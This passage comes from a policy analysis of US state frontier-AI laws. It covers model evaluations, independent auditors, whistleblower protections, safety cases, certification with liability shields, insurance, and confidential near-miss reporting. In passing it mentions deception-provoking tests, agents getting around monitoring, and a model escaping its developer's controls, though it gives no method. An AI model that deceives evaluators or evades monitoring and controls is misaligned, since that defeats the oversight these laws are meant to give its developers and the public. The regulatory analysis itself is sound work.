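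The Code comes closest to requiring a proper test. Evaluators should get enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exception saves money on minor updates, but it gives developers a reason to describe a major update as a minor one.

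The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception does some good, because without it the developers that tested hardest would have the most to report. A state could still ask for those results separately.

### Auditors and employees

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year who has experience with the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit.

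These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an Illinois developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so it can replace a strict one with a more accommodating one the next year. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly after researchers stopped plants from choosing and paying them. The Illinois law also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and if officials ask to see more, it may still remove details to protect trade secrets or security.

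Assigning auditors at random would be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms will qualify, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience with formal audits. Illinois could at least require state approval for any change of auditor and use the fees it already charges developers to pay for a few surprise rechecks.

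New York relies more on officials. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the state review the frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It is too early to say how closely either will scrutinise developers.

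Employees may know things that neither auditors nor officials think to ask about. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents when they report having reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update her each month on what they have done about her report.

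Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the standard is too high because an employee would need more than a good-faith concern and companies will try to interpret phrases such as "materially contribute" narrowly. An engineer who has seen three worrying test results may not know whether the problem could cause 50 deaths or none.

An employee may find it easier to get protection by reporting a breach of the law's transparency duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these duties are binding, so an employee who reports a breach is protected. Kodama and Chen add that this applies to every employee based in California, not only to risk staff. The employee then has to show only that she had reasonable cause to think the company had broken its framework or misled the public. But her protection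 then depends on what the company promised, and a vaguer framework leaves her less to report.

Illinois has similar protections for risk staff but lacks California's special rule on the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which leaves employees there with the state's general law. None of the three AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward.

### Releasing only after a safety case

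The most demanding proposal would reverse the default, so that a developer could not release a system until the regulator had accepted its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators already require them for offshore oil and gas installations. The proposal corresponds to the ban in the running example, under which a developer that stays silent earns nothing.

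The strongest practical objection to requiring safety cases is that nobody yet knows how to write a reliable one for a general-purpose model. Such a model can fail in too many ways, so the regulator might have to either reject every case or accept cases that are confidently worded but unreliable. A safety case for a narrower claim, for instance that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, would be easier to test.

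The other objection is delay. Suppose a system would be in use for 20 months before a newer one replaced it, with its benefits and expected harm spread evenly over that time. Society would lose an average of 4.4 for each month of waiting. Full information saves 18, or 13 after subtracting a safety case that costs 5, so the requirement would do more harm than good if the wait exceeded about three months. Both the developer and the people who could have used the product would bear the loss.

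That calculation assumes that one system in five is high-hazard and that the worst accident costs $1 billion. If the worst accident cost $10 billion, a wait of several months would be easy to justify. The argument over safety cases is therefore largely about how bad accidents could be, which current tests can't settle. A regulator unsure of the answer could start by allowing a limited release, as Guerreiro and colleagues suggest, and ask for a full safety case only before a developer removes the limit or publishes the model's weights.

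A rule about release also does not cover models used only inside the company. A developer waiting for approval would have a strong incentive to use its new model internally in the meantime. To cover internal use, the regulator would have to require the safety case before that use becomes extensive, when the developer has had the least time to study the model.

There is little sign that the existing laws slow developers down. Latham & Watkins told clients that, for more than a year, developers already complying with the California and New York laws would need no significant new spending to comply with the Illinois law. This suggests that the laws require little of them.

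### Licensed auditors and a liability shield

Under a second proposal, the state would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over accidents. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, took this approach. It is attractive because private bodies can pay for scarce experts and can update their standards faster than a legislature can. The legal protection would also reward developers for opening their records, whereas the present laws rely only on small fines.

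But shielding certified developers from lawsuits can undo what liability achieves. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes gains nothing by fooling the auditor. With the shield, a false pass is worth 40 to it again. Certifiers that compete for clients would also be tempted to attract them by being lenient.

The state could reduce both problems by choosing the certifier, rechecking some of its work and cancelling the shield if the developer had withheld evidence. It could also limit the shield to punitive damages, so that victims would still get compensation. Each of these changes makes certification less valuable to developers, who won't apply for it if the state goes too far.

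### Liability with money behind it

Other reformers would make developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to show that they can pay, through insurance or a bond. This doesn't delay a release or require the regulator to understand the model. A developer that expects to pay for harm will also act on its engineers' private doubts, which no filing rule can capture.

Its weakness is that an accident could cost far more than the insurer covers. Suppose an insurer covers the first $1 billion of an accident that would cost $5 billion. The insurer would want safeguards worth buying to avoid a $1 billion loss, but would have no reason to pay for the extra precautions that the other $4 billion would justify. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk, so they might charge careful and careless developers about the same premium.

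A bond puts the developer's own money at risk, but it favours companies rich enough to post one. A bond doesn't influence a developer that believes its system is harmless, and insurance does so only if the insurer disagrees and charges a higher premium.

### Reports that can't hurt the sender

Under the remaining and least dramatic proposal, developers would report near misses as well as disasters in confidence, and the state would promise not to use the reports to punish them. American aviation has a system of this kind. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

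Current AI laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but they don't prevent a state from using a report against the developer that sent it. In Illinois, developers report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines. In California, they report to an emergency office, which may pass the report on.

Such a promise could make even small fines useful. Suppose that reporting a near miss creates a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the developer $100 million. The report has an expected cost of $5 million, so a maximum fine of $1 million won't persuade the developer to send it, even if the state would certainly discover the omission. If the state removes the risk of the lawsuit and writing the report costs $10,000, the same fine is enough as long as the chance of detection is above 1%.

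This doesn't help with news that would lead to stricter requirements, because the developer would still lose the 40 and still be wary of the ratchet effect. Protection works best for information that helps everyone and does the sender little harm, such as a new way in which agents get around monitoring.

A fair objection is that a company might use such a system to escape punishment for its mistakes. As with an amnesty, the state should therefore protect only the report, not the facts in it. It should also exclude deliberate violations and accidents that have already hurt someone. The regulator would need clear categories of what to report, because developers that run hundreds of thousands of tests could overwhelm it with trivial failures.

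Confidential reports can also leak. A full account of how a model escaped its developer's controls could help an attacker defeat those controls. If four governments each held a copy, and each had a 2% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be almost 8%. Governments could instead share one secure archive, or send inspectors to read the most sensitive records at the developer's offices. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read such records on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions make a leak less likely, but they also make the auditor's conclusions harder for anyone else to check.
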